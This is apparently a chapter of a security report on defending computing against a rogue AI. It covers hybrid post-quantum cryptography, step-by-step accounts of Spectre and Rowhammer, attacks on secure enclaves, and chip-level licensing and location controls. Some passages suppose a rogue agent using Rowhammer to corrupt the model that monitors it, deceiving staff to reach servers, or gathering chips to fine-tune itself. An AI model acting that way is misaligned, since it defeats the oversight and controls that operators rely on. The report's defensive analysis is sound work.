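A hybrid is only as strong as its stronger part against a given attacker. Curve25519 adds nothing against a large quantum computer, so against one the hybrid is no stronger than ML-KEM alone. If the rumor about elliptic curves is true, Curve25519 also provides less backup against ordinary computers than people expected, 85 bits instead of 128.

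### One attacker, two schemes

The argument for hybrids assumes that the two schemes are unlikely to fail together. Schemes with related mathematics can fail together. For example, RSA and elliptic curves would make a poor hybrid because the same quantum algorithm breaks both. Lattices and elliptic curves have much less in common, and Anthropic and OpenAI say the post-quantum standards rest on different principles from those they found weak.

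However, even unrelated schemes face the same attacker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that AI becomes so good at this kind of mathematics that each scheme has a 50% chance of being broken. Otherwise, each has a 1% chance. Overall, each scheme then has a 5.9% chance of being broken. If the two were independent, the chance of both being broken would be about 0.35%, but here it is 2.5%, about seven times as high. The hybrid still cuts the risk by more than half, but by far less than it would if the schemes were independent.

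The events of late 2026 are consistent with this, although one case is weak evidence. If Valsorda is right, AI models found attacks on both ML-KEM and Curve25519, the two halves of the most widely used hybrid, within a few months. The attack on ML-KEM is far from practical, but the one on Curve25519 may be usable in practice.

AI models' failed attempts to find attacks also provide some reassurance. Valsorda finds the lattice papers reassuring because they show that the AI companies are examining ML-KEM and ML-DSA and found no better attack than the one reported. How reassuring this is depends on what the companies tried, so the Cryptography Incident Review Group wants them to publish which schemes resisted attack and how much effort went into each. int08h quotes a report that OpenAI's chief research officer had told researchers to stop using AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography,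 including factoring and lattice problems. Schneier expects such restraint to help for only a few months, until openly available models catch up. Meanwhile, it would leave defenders knowing less about which schemes are strong.

This kind of testing shares a weakness with AI monitors. If the models at every company tend to overlook the same approach, their combined failure to break a scheme is weaker evidence than it seems. A rogue model that is more capable or trained differently might find an attack they missed. Testing by human cryptographers and by models that work in different ways would strengthen the evidence.

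The best way to limit the shared risk is to choose at least one component that assumes very little. This is easy for signatures because almost every signature scheme already relies on a hash function to shorten the document. Adding a hash-based signature to ML-DSA therefore introduces hardly any new assumption, and the pair stays secure as long as the hash function does. Hash-based signatures are larger, however. The smallest in NIST's hash-based standard takes 7,856 bytes, compared with 2,420 for the smallest version of ML-DSA and 64 for a typical elliptic-curve signature.

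Key exchange is harder because it needs some mathematical structure. Adding an unstructured lattice scheme to ML-KEM would help if the weak point were the pattern in ML-KEM's coefficients, but not if somebody found a general method for solving noisy linear equations. An operator who controls both ends of a link can avoid the problem by delivering AES keys by hand.

### Replacing a broken algorithm

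Algorithm agility means designing a system so that its operators can quickly replace one cryptographic scheme with another. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, treats it as a better measure of readiness than confidence in any one algorithm. If AI can take just a week to weaken a scheme that had resisted attack for decades, nobody can be sure which scheme will need replacing next.

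Agile systems usually let the two sides of a connection choose a scheme from a list that both support. In a downgrade attack, someone interferes with the negotiation so that the two sides settle on the weakest scheme. Operators therefore have to remove broken schemes as well as add new ones. Hurst gives the example of certificate authorities, where a browser that trusts a new, strong key is still exposed if it also trusts an old key whose signatures an attacker can forge.

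Replacing a cipher doesn't protect messages that an attacker has already recorded, because the attacker can decrypt the stored copies when a better attack appears. Long-lived secrets therefore need strong encryption from the start. A weak signature scheme, by contrast, does most of its harm only if systems still accept it once forgery becomes possible.

Changing schemes in a hurry has its own risks. Ryan thinks that people who rushed to respond to the lattice papers would be more likely to lose data through a mistake than through the attack.

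The most delicate part is the mechanism that delivers the change. A device accepts new software only if the manufacturer's signature is valid. An attacker who learns to forge that signature before the device has received its replacement scheme can use the update system to install malicious code. The update signature should therefore rest on the weakest assumption available, even if every other part of the system uses something faster. The NSA's current list of approved algorithms, which Stern (2026) presents, includes two hash-based schemes, LMS and XMSS, for signing software and firmware. Both require the signer to keep a careful record of which one-time keys it has used, which is easier for a manufacturer than for a web server handling thousands of connections a second.

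Some devices can't switch to a new signature algorithm, because the code that checks the signature is fixed in the chip. Hurst suggests that buyers ask suppliers how to change the algorithm a device uses to check its firmware. If the only way is to replace the circuit board, the buyer can still choose another product.

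## Spectre, Rowhammer and the limits of hardware isolation

Proofs about a program hold only if the processor works as its manual describes, and encryption fails if another program can read the key from memory. Most computers run programs from many sources at once and rely on the hardware to keep them apart. An AI agent that writes and runs its own code is one such program. Since 2014, researchers have repeatedly shown that a program can get around this separation even when the software has no bugs.

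### How a processor keeps programs apart

A processor has at least two modes. It runs the operating system's kernel in privileged mode, where code can run any instruction. It runs every other program in user mode, where the processor blocks instructions that would change what programs are allowed to do. A user program has to go through the kernel to open a file.

Each program also has its own set of memory addresses. The processor translates these into physical locations using page tables, which the kernel maintains. Two programs can both use address 1,000 and reach different places in memory. If the table has no entry for an address, the access fails, so a program can't even refer to memory that the kernel hasn't given it.

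Virtual machines apply the same arrangement to whole operating systems. A program called a hypervisor gives each guest operating system what looks like a whole computer, and a second set of page tables keeps the guests out of each other's memory. Cloud companies use this to rent one server to several customers. Graphics processors (GPUs) and network cards can read main memory directly, so many computers have a unit called the IOMMU that limits which memory each device can reach.

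A secure enclave protects a program, or a whole virtual machine, from the kernel, the hypervisor and the owner of the computer, all of which it would normally have to trust. The processor encrypts the enclave's data before sending it to the memory chips. It can also produce an attestation, a signed report containing a hash of the software loaded into the enclave. A customer checks the report before sending any secrets. An AI developer could use an enclave to keep a model's weights from a data center's staff, and a regulator could use attestation to check that a distant machine runs the approved software.

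All these mechanisms are meant to stop a program from reading or changing memory without permission. According to *RowHammer* (2019), this requires that an access to one address have no unintended side effects on data at other addresses. A program can use Spectre to read memory without permission and Rowhammer to change it.

### How Spectre works

A processor can take several hundred clock cycles to fetch a value from main memory. To avoid waiting, it keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called the cache. It also guesses what the program will do next and starts on that work early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results and continues along the correct path. Designers assumed that this made wrong guesses harmless.

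The earlier example program returns the contents of one of 16 memory slots after checking that the requested number n is at least 0 and less than 16. Suppose it then uses the value it found to look something up in a second table with 256 entries.

1. The attacker sends many valid requests. The processor learns to expect that the check will pass.
2. The attacker asks for slot 5,000 at a moment when the limit of 16 is not in the cache. While the processor waits for the limit to arrive, it guesses that the check will pass and goes ahead.
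3. Slot 5,000 holds one byte of somebody's password, with the value 83. The processor reads it and fetches entry 83 of the second table, which puts that entry in the cache.
4. The limit arrives, the check fails, and the processor discards everything it did since the guess. The program returns an error, as it should. But entry 83 is still in the cache.
5. The attacker times how long it takes to read each of the 256 entries. Entry 83 comes back faster than the rest, so the secret byte was 83.

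Repeating this reveals the rest of the password. The timing is a side channel because the information comes from how long the hardware takes, not from the program's output.

In *Spectre Attacks*, Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018) made this work without physical access on Intel and AMD processors and on Arm-based phone chips from Samsung and Qualcomm. Even a JavaScript program that runs when someone visits a web page could read data belonging to the browser process that ran it.

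Spectre works even against a correct program. A proof that the program never reads outside its 16 slots remains valid, but it assumes a processor that doesn't guess which instructions to run next. *BP* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) uses nearly the same few lines of code as an example. Someone could have proved which parts of the cache that code can change, and until January 2018 most experts would have believed that the result held for real computers.

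### Eight years of repairs

In another version, Spectre v2, the attacker misleads the processor about where a program will jump next, so that it briefly runs a piece of the victim's code chosen by the attacker. Chipmakers and operating system developers responded by clearing or separating the records used to predict jumps when the processor switches between programs and the kernel. Kocher and colleagues had warned that such fixes would be stopgaps, and that a sound solution would need new processor designs and a public definition of what a processor may leak.

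In August 2026, two MIT researchers demonstrated an attack that exploits the few nanoseconds between when a processor clears its branch predictor and when it uses it. According to Bada (2026), in *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET*, AMD fixed the problem, while Intel chose to pay a bounty instead. 凤凰网's *快更新！AMD警告新漏洞18分钟读取密码文件* (2026) reports that an attacker with an ordinary user account on an AMD Ryzen 7 4700G machine, with the standard protections on, could read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes a second with 92% accuracy. In five of ten runs, the attack found and read the file of password hashes, taking 18 minutes on average. Linux now has a patch.

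The next month, the VUSec group disclosed Branch Target Reuse, an attack on just-in-time compilers (Kovacs, 2026, *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*). These compilers translate code into machine instructions while a program runs, and browsers and the Linux kernel both contain one. The attack can leak the hash of a Linux administrator's password within minutes (Underhill, 2026, *New Spectre Attack Leaks Linux Root Password Hash in Minutes*).

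SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that all the major Spectre variants worked in tests on commercial chips from SiFive and T-Head that use the newer RISC-V design. On one chip, the researchers read kernel memory at 338 bytes a second. Existing software defenses don't carry over directly to RISC-V. Switching suppliers therefore helps little, much as it does with prompt injection, because nearly all fast processors guess which instructions to run next.

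Like the covert channels across an air gap, these attacks are too slow to copy a model but fast enough to steal keys. At 338 bytes a second, copying a terabyte of weights would take about 94 years. Even the slower MIT attack would read a 256-bit key in about six seconds after finding it, plus some time for repeat reads to correct errors.

### How Rowhammer works

Main memory, or DRAM, stores each bit as a tiny electric charge. The charge leaks, so the computer refreshes each row of cells, typically every 32 or 64 milliseconds. To read anything in a row, the chip has to open the whole row, and each opening slightly disturbs the rows next to it.

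1. A program finds two of its own memory locations that lie in the rows on either side of a row belonging to someone else.
2. It reads them in turn as fast as it can, and makes sure that each read reaches the memory chip and doesn't stop at the cache.
3. Some weak cell in the middle row loses enough charge that its bit flips before the next refresh.
4. The refresh reads the wrong value and restores it at full strength, so the error stays.

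A program carrying out a Rowhammer attack accesses only its own memory, so the page tables don't block it. Murray and van Oorschot point out that formal models assume only a write to a memory cell can change it.

A flipped bit may only cause a crash, but a flip in a page table is more dangerous. Page tables are stored in the same memory as everything else, so their bits can flip too. One changed bit can make an entry point to a different physical location. If that location holds another page table, the attacker can edit that table and gain access to all of memory.

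### From 139,000 accesses to 9,600

The first rigorous study, in 2014, found errors in 110 of 129 memory modules from three manufacturers, including every module made in 2012 and 2013. The weakest module needed 139,000 openings of one row to produce an error, as *RowHammer* (2016) recounts. *Revisiting RowHammer* (Kim, Patel and colleagues, 2020) repeated the measurement on 1,580 chips with the protections disabled. The weakest chip needed 9,600 openings, 4,800 for each of two neighboring rows.

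*ABACuS* (2023) compares chips by the same measure, the minimum number of times an attacker must open each of the two rows beside a target row to flip a bit in it. That minimum fell from 69,200 in chips made in 2010–2013 to 4,800 in chips made in 2019–2020, a factor of 14.4. The newer figure is for low-power memory of the kind used in phones. For DDR4, the usual desktop and server memory of the time, the minimum was 10,000, a drop by a factor of 6.9. The minimum fell because manufacturers increase capacity by making cells smaller and packing them closer together, which makes them disturb one another more easily.

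A chip can open a row about once every 50 nanoseconds, so the 139,000 openings needed in 2014 took around 7 milliseconds. Opening rows 9,600 times takes about half a millisecond, so an attacker can make more than a hundred attempts in the 64 milliseconds between refreshes.

### Defenses that attackers could learn

Manufacturers added a defense called target row refresh to DDR4 chips. It detects rows that a program opens unusually often and refreshes their neighbors early, but it can track only a few rows at a time. The TRRespass attack overwhelmed the tracker by opening many rows at once. The later Blacksmith attack used decoy rows to occupy the tracker while hammering the real targets harder, and flipped up to 550,000 bits per gigabyte.

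DDR5, the next generation, resisted Rowhammer for a while. *TFL* (2026) attributes this to better protections rather than sturdier cells. The first successful attack, ZenHammer, flipped bits on only one of ten modules. In 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich and Google developed a more effective attack, Phoenix. They reverse-engineered the memory's hidden tracking scheme and found access patterns that it missed (Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues, *Phoenix*, 2026). The attack worked on all 15 modules they tried, all from SK Hynix, the largest DRAM manufacturer, and took full control of an ordinary desktop computer in as little as 109 seconds.

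Attacks on the memory of GPUs, the chips that AI models run on, appeared the same year. NVIDIA recommended turning on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores an extra byte with every 16 bytes of data. ECC repairs one flipped bit per group and detects two, but three can get past it. It stopped every GPU attack until Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found a way to flip thousands of times more bits.

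| Attack | Memory | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| ZenHammer (2024) | DDR5 | Flips on 1 of 10 modules |
| Phoenix (2025) | DDR5 from SK Hynix | Flips on 15 of 15 modules; full control of a desktop |
| GPUHammer (2025) | GDDR6 graphics memory, ECC off | 16 flips per gigabyte; one flip cut an AI model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% |
| GeForge (2026) | GDDR6, ECC off | 1,171 flips on one card and 202 on another; full control of the host computer |
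| GPUThor (2026) | GDDR6, ECC off | 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte |
| GPUThor (2026) | GDDR6, ECC on | About one GPU crash an hour; unauthorized privileges |

The accuracy figure for GPUHammer comes from Tom's Hardware's *New 'GeForge' and 'GDDRHammer' attacks can fully infiltrate your system*, and the figures for GeForge come from Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). Each attack needed only permission to run ordinary programs on the machine, not physical access. Developers give that permission to AI agents that do machine-learning work.

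The IOMMU and ECC, two settings that an administrator might trust, have each failed against at least one attack. GeForge and a similar attack, GDDRHammer, required the IOMMU to be off, but GPUBreach, another attack from 2026, gained control with it on. With ECC on, Lin and colleagues exploited triple bit flips that the code missed. They also exploited double flips that it detected, because the GPU took about 10 milliseconds to shut down after detecting one, and the attacker's program could use the corrupted data in that time.

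An agent that can run code on the same GPU as the model monitoring it might use Rowhammer to damage the monitor's accuracy enough that it misses what the agent does, without breaking into anything. Nobody has demonstrated this, and flipping the right bit in a particular model would take skill and luck.

The successful attacks were all on GDDR6 memory. Tom's Hardware reports that most of the 25 GDDR6 cards tested were vulnerable to Rowhammer, but the attacks did not work on the newer GDDR6X and GDDR7. The largest AI models mostly run on chips with another type of memory, HBM. These other types may still prove vulnerable, since DDR4 and DDR5 also looked safe at first.

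### Enclaves and the $159 circuit board

In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on enclaves. They built a device that sits between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory and records the traffic. Its off-the-shelf parts cost less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025).

The memory traffic is encrypted, but the same data written to the same address always produces the same encrypted output. An attacker can therefore build a dictionary that matches encrypted outputs to the original data, which works well when the data can take only a few values. *TEE.fail* (2025) used this method to extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's latest enclaves, including some of the keys that sign attestations. An attacker with such a key can sign a false attestation for any machine. *TEE.fail* used one to run AI workloads without GPU protection while still passing NVIDIA's checks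 for it.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presents a cheaper and more capable attack, which uses a $159 board to make chosen writes to memory disappear. The processor can confirm that data in memory is properly encrypted but not that it is recent, so it accepts the old contents. On Intel's TDX, the researchers switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, read its memory, and then restored the original setting. They also made their own machine, running software of their choice, produce a valid attestation for someone else's approved software. A stricter Intel setting prevents the first attack but not the second. DDRop also interferes with protected machines on AMD's SEV-SNP.

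Both attacks require physical access to the server. Intel and AMD exclude such attacks from what their enclaves promise to prevent, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces that the company plans no fix for TEE.fail. This exclusion is defensible for a chipmaker, but companies sell confidential computing as protection from the cloud provider itself, whose staff can physically access the server.

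The need for physical access is a real obstacle for a rogue AI, which would have to bribe, hire or deceive a person. But one short visit is enough, because DDRop takes minutes to install and the rest of the attack runs in software. De Meulemeester and colleagues list tampering during shipping as another way to gain access, which would not require entering the data center.

### Remedies that change the guarantee

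Many of the repairs so far close one route and leave the underlying promise as it was. Four remedies go further.

If a tracker has room for only a few rows, an attacker can try to learn how it chooses them. Per-row activation counting gives every row its own counter. When a count gets too high, the chip raises an alert, and normal traffic pauses while the chip refreshes the neighboring rows. According to *ARTA* (2026), per-row activation counting was added to the DDR5 standard in April 2024, and one round of these refreshes takes 410 nanoseconds. Knowing exactly how the counters work gives an attacker no advantage, provided the alert limit is below the number of openings that flips a bit.

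Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* notes that current DDR5 systems don't support per-row counting, but that LPDDR6 and coming versions of DDR5 should. The counters take up some space, and updating one every time a row is opened takes time. Another program can also time the pauses. *An Empirical Framework for Quantifying DRAM Read-Disturbance-Induced System Failure Probability (QRD)* (2026) cites two 2025 papers on information leaks that Rowhammer defenses create, one of them specifically about per-row counting.

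The alternative is to refresh memory more often. Tripling the refresh rate stopped Phoenix and slowed the test system by 8.4%, according to SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against DDR5*. The slowdown grows as memory cells shrink. Kim, Patel and colleagues simulated an earlier defense that refreshes neighboring rows at random, and it reduced performance by 8% for a chip that fails at 4,800 openings per row. For a hypothetical chip that fails at 128, the defense that scaled best reduced performance by 80%.

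Page tables control which memory a program can reach, but not how long anything takes. Time protection, which researchers are adding to the seL4 microkernel, extends isolation to timing. The kernel gives each program its own share of the large cache. When it switches between programs, it clears the smaller caches and the predictors, then waits so that every switch takes the same time. A Spectre attack could still make the processor guess wrong, but the attacker would find no timing differences to measure.

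Waiting a fixed time at each switch between programs requires knowing the longest that a switch could take. Heiser reports that seL4's original timing analysis went out of date after Arm stopped publishing how long its instructions take, and that his group has redone it for open RISC-V processors. The processor must also offer a way to clear everything a program leaves behind. If, for example, a processor switched programs 100 times a second and each switch took an extra 50 microseconds, it would lose 0.5% of its time. Programs that need a big cache slow down more, because each gets only part of it. Time protection also doesn't help much when two programs run at the same moment on different cores and compete for the same connection to memory.

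CHERI, a processor extension from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, attaches limits to every pointer, the value a program uses to refer to a place in memory. A pointer to an array of 16 slots would carry the array's start and end and a hidden mark that software can't forge. The hardware would then block a request for slot 5,000, even if the programmer forgot to check the slot number. Page tables protect programs from each other in blocks of memory, usually 4,096 bytes each. CHERI can protect a single object, and can also separate parts of one program.

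CHERI doubles the size of pointers from 64 to 128 bits. A list whose items each hold one 8-byte number and one pointer grows from 16 to 32 bytes per item, so half as many items fit in the cache. A plain table of numbers hardly grows. CHERI also needs new chips and recompiled software. It removes many of the software bugs that attackers use, which is probably its main value against a rogue AI. It doesn't by itself stop Rowhammer, and it stops Spectre only if the processor also enforces CHERI's memory access limits during speculative execution.

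Spectre and Rowhammer exploit hardware that the attacker and victim share. If the two run on separate computers, they no longer share a cache, branch predictor or memory chips. This defense needs no new technology and works against variants nobody has found yet.

The cost of running jobs on separate servers depends on their size. Ten customers who each need a tenth of a server could share one, but separating them takes ten. A company that already fills hundreds of servers pays almost nothing extra, and this is true of AI developers for most of their work. Separation costs more for small tasks, such as the thousands of short sessions in which agents run code. Developers can keep those sessions on shared machines if the machines hold nothing a session could steal or damage except other sessions.

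### What isolation is still good for

Page tables and virtual machines still contain crashes and ordinary malware that doesn't attempt hardware attacks. But an operator who expects a skilled attacker to run its own code for hours on the same chip as something valuable should assume that secrets on the chip will leak and that the attacker may take over the machine.

An AI agent's code should run on a physically separate computer that holds no keys, model weights or monitoring software, so an agent that takes over the machine won't find them there. Another device should enforce the rules on what that computer may send out, since the agent might control the computer's own firewall. The connection between the two should carry only simple messages and never allow direct memory access, because researchers have made limited versions of both Spectre and Rowhammer work over networks.

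A verified kernel such as seL4 is still worth having on the agent's machine, even though its proofs don't cover hardware attacks, because it removes the easier attack route of exploiting software bugs.

Enclaves are useful against remote attackers and against staff who can log in but can't open the rack. An attestation report can be false even when its signature is valid, so a report from a server in a guarded room deserves more trust than an identical report from a server held by someone with a reason to cheat.

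### Does AI make these flaws easier to find?

Human researchers, mostly at universities, are credited with the attacks above. The documented discoveries by AI models are in related areas: bugs in operating systems and libraries, weaknesses in cryptography, and flaws in a root of trust, the small piece of hardware or firmware that every later security check relies on.

According to Google's account of Phoenix, manufacturers keep their tracking schemes secret, and the schemes differ between makers and even between models, so an attacker has to work out each one by experiment. Google and its partner Antmicro built special test boards for this. An AI model would probably be good at repeatedly proposing patterns, running them and checking whether a bit flipped. Each test would also give a clear result, and that kind of feedback has helped AI elsewhere. A rogue model would have more trouble getting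 the test boards, but it could try patterns on whatever machine it was already running on.

Defenders can use the same tools to test chips before selling them, but any flaws they miss can be hard to fix afterward. Linux developers could patch the MIT attack in software, but the Phoenix researchers point out that memory modules already in use can't be updated and will stay vulnerable for years (The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025)).

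## Limits built into AI chips

Enclaves and page tables limit what a program can read and change. Some researchers also want AI chips to have coarser limits on whether a chip runs at all, where it runs, and how many other chips it can work with. These limits would rely on signatures, counters and timing, not on a trained model. Most are still designs, intended mainly for use against governments and smugglers rather than a rogue AI.

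### Why computing power is a point of control

People can copy algorithms and training data almost for free, but not chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that outsiders can detect large training runs by their power use and regulators can count a chip's operations.

Few companies make the best chips. Nvidia designs most of them. TSMC in Taiwan made over 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, and the Dutch company ASML supplies the machines that print the finest circuits. High-end AI chips were less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Rules for them would therefore affect almost no other electronics.

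The few companies that make AI chips can't always control who gets them. CSIS reports that the Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. Detection is also limited, because electricity readings don't show whether chips are training AI or running a weather simulation.

### How many chips a rogue model needs

Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip released in 2022, has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, draws up to 700 watts, and performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training.

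Running a model takes few AI chips. Kimi K2, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion weights. At 8 bits each, they take up about a terabyte, which would fit in the memory of 13 H100s. Two standard servers with 16 chips in total would hold the weights and the working memory. The servers would draw about 20 kilowatts, roughly as much as 17 average American homes. Rounding the weights to 4 bits would let the model fit on one server.

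Training a model takes far more chips than running one. O'Gara and colleagues estimate that a typical leading developer's cluster has more than 100,000 H100s. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. At 40% of their top speed, 100,000 H100s would finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days and draw about 130 megawatts, including their servers. The 16 chips that can run Kimi K2 would need about 500 years for the same run.

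A rogue model could also fine-tune itself instead of training a successor from scratch. Ansari estimates that this typically takes less than 1% of the original training computation. If the original training took 10²⁶ operations, 1,000 chips would finish 1% of that in the same 29 days.

Training doesn't have to happen in one building. Startups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections, and one project synchronized its machines only every 38 minutes. The largest of these models is a hundredth the size of Kimi K2, and nobody has shown that the method works at the scale of the largest models. Still, all these thresholds are falling as algorithms improve.

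Limits on computing power are therefore much better at stopping a rogue model from training a stronger successor than at stopping it from running.

### Licenses that expire

Offline licensing would disable a chip unless somebody in authority keeps renewing its permission to run. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) gives a detailed design, which works roughly like this:

1. The chip generates a random number and sends it to the licensing authority, which could be a regulator or the manufacturer.
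2. The authority signs a license that contains this number and permits a certain amount of use.
3. The chip checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits. It also checks the number, so an old license won't work twice.
4. A counter on the chip falls as the chip works. When it reaches zero, essential operations stop until a new license arrives.

The design repeats this check in thousands of "security blocks" spread across the chip, each guarding a circuit the chip needs. At about 40,000 transistors a block, 10,000 blocks would take up 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari doubts that such small blocks leave enough room for defenses against side channels.

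A 2024 RAND report proposed a milder penalty, in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its normal performance. That would ruin a smuggled chip's value but is a poor defense against a rogue AI, because a cluster of 100,000 chips at 1% speed still does the work of 1,000, enough for the month of fine-tuning above. To defend against a rogue model, an expired license should stop the chip completely.

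*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, instead proposes putting the check in a single hardened security module, which would also block the chip if its firmware was out of date. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to build it. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes a firmware update that might be ready within a year because the H100 already seems to have the necessary security features.

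The embedded blocks check an elliptic-curve signature against a permanent public key, a weakness that became more serious in December 2026. If the chips used a 256-bit curve, and such curves are as weak as cryptographers now suspect, an attacker who broke that one key could license every chip that contains it, and the manufacturer couldn't replace the key. Hash-based signatures would be better for a new design.

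### Location checks

A location check measures how far away a chip could be. A landmark server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its private key and sends it back. The server checks the signature and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometers. If the server is in Singapore, that rules out mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometers away.

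Someone trying to cheat can delay the chip's reply, but that only makes the chip seem farther away. To make it seem closer than it is, they would have to extract the chip's private key, or move the component that holds it, and answer from the permitted location. GPS is easier to fake, and its signals often can't get through data center walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out.

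If the check fails, the server's operator learns that something is wrong, and officials can investigate. A stricter version, called region locking, would disable the chip.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) estimated in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that a software-only location verification system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is more cautious, calling the cost feasible but "non-trivial" and the method useful mainly for generating leads to follow up with physical inspections.

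### Limits on connecting many chips

Large training runs need chips that exchange data very quickly. RAND's "Fixed Set" proposal would allow fast links only within a group of chips authorized in advance. A related idea would cap traffic leaving such a group at 1 gigabyte a second, while H100s in the same server can exchange up to 900. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the links so that each chip could verify which others it is connected to. A chip that failed the check would get only the slow connection.

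Sixteen chips would probably fit inside any permitted group, so this limit would not stop a rogue model from running. It might hinder training, but new training methods that need less communication are making the limit less effective. Ansari cites research showing that large-scale training can work with a hundredth of the bandwidth. He also considers limits built into the chip speculative.

### Tamper detection

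All these checks happen on a device that the owner can take apart. A tamper-evident chip shows permanent signs of interference, which is enough if inspectors visit occasionally. A tamper-responsive chip disables itself when it detects interference.

The most ambitious proposal is FlexHEG, described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025). It would seal each AI chip in an enclosure with a second, openly designed "guarantee processor" that monitors all data going in and out. If somebody broke the seal, the device would wipe its secret keys, including the one it uses to sign claims about its work. It could also blow microscopic fuses to ruin the chip.

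The guarantee processor could enforce rules, such as a limit on the computation that goes into one model. Any change to the rules could require signatures from a group of governments. The processor would block any chip that missed an update, which might be due every three months. Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper response separate from this processor so that nobody can trigger the response remotely.

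### What chips already contain

| Control | In shipped chips | Still a design |
|---|---|---|
| Expiring licenses | Signed firmware; licenses that unlock paid features on some Intel processors | Licenses that a regulator renews |
| Location checks | Identity keys and attestation on the H100 | A global network of landmark servers |
| Connection limits | Fast links within a server | An enforced cap outside an authorized group |
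| Tamper detection | Little protection against an owner with tools | Sealed enclosures that wipe keys |

Location checks are the chip limit closest to being used. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that engineers have demonstrated them on H100s.

Nvidia has already limited cryptocurrency mining on some of its gaming cards, and *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* cites this as a precedent in favor of chip controls. But in 2021 Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the limit on one card, and by 2022 mining software had bypassed it on others. Although Nvidia had less at stake than a government would, the episode shows how one mistake or software trick can remove the limits on many chips at once.

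### The case against

Nvidia opposes built-in kill switches under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." It argues that a switch would also give hackers a target. Foreign customers are suspicious of hidden controls too. In 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips had location tracking and remote shutdown (Schneier 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Buyers who distrust American chips have more reason to buy chips without any controls.

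Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, but the danger is real for licensing. An attacker who stole the authority's signing key could license any chip. Shutting down the licensing servers would stop hospitals' AI systems and the systems that monitor other models once their licenses expired. Longer licenses would reduce that risk but slow a deliberate shutdown. Requiring several signers helps protect against a stolen key but makes an accidental outage more likely.

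The objection is weaker against location checks, which can't stop a chip from running without added region locking. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that smugglers could route the signals through proxies, but a proxy adds delay, so it can't make a distant chip seem close. The article argues more convincingly that knowing a chip is in Singapore doesn't reveal who is using it.

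Owners can also attack the chip physically. Petrie and Aarne (2025) write in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that an attacker can replace the firmware and disturb the chip's voltage at the moment it checks the signature, which can make the check pass. Ansari thinks even states couldn't plausibly carry out the most elaborate physical attacks on thousands of chips one by one. A flaw in the licensing code would be a bigger problem because an attacker could exploit it remotely on every chip. Rogue models may be good at finding such flaws, so the code should be small enough for developers to prove it correct.

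Controls built into new chips also don't limit chips already sold. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in controls would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in leading AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. Firmware could reach existing chips sooner, but owners who want to avoid the limits have good reason not to install it.

### The Chip Security Act

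As of December 5, 2026, no US law requires any of these controls. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require exporters to secure advanced AI chips with a "chip security mechanism" within a year of the law taking effect. The mechanism is meant to reveal whether anyone has diverted the chips, mainly to China.

The requirement is loose enough to allow periodic audits, location pings and, in a 2025 draft from the House Rules Committee, certifications by American companies that their chips are accounted for. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, in which prosecutors allege a scheme that showed inspectors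 dummy servers with copied serial numbers.

The bill also states that it does not require a kill switch or geofencing, according to *The Chip Security Act* by the CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill. It would help officials find smuggled chips but would not require a way to turn them off.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, had called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him tracking was feasible (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia has not confirmed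 this.

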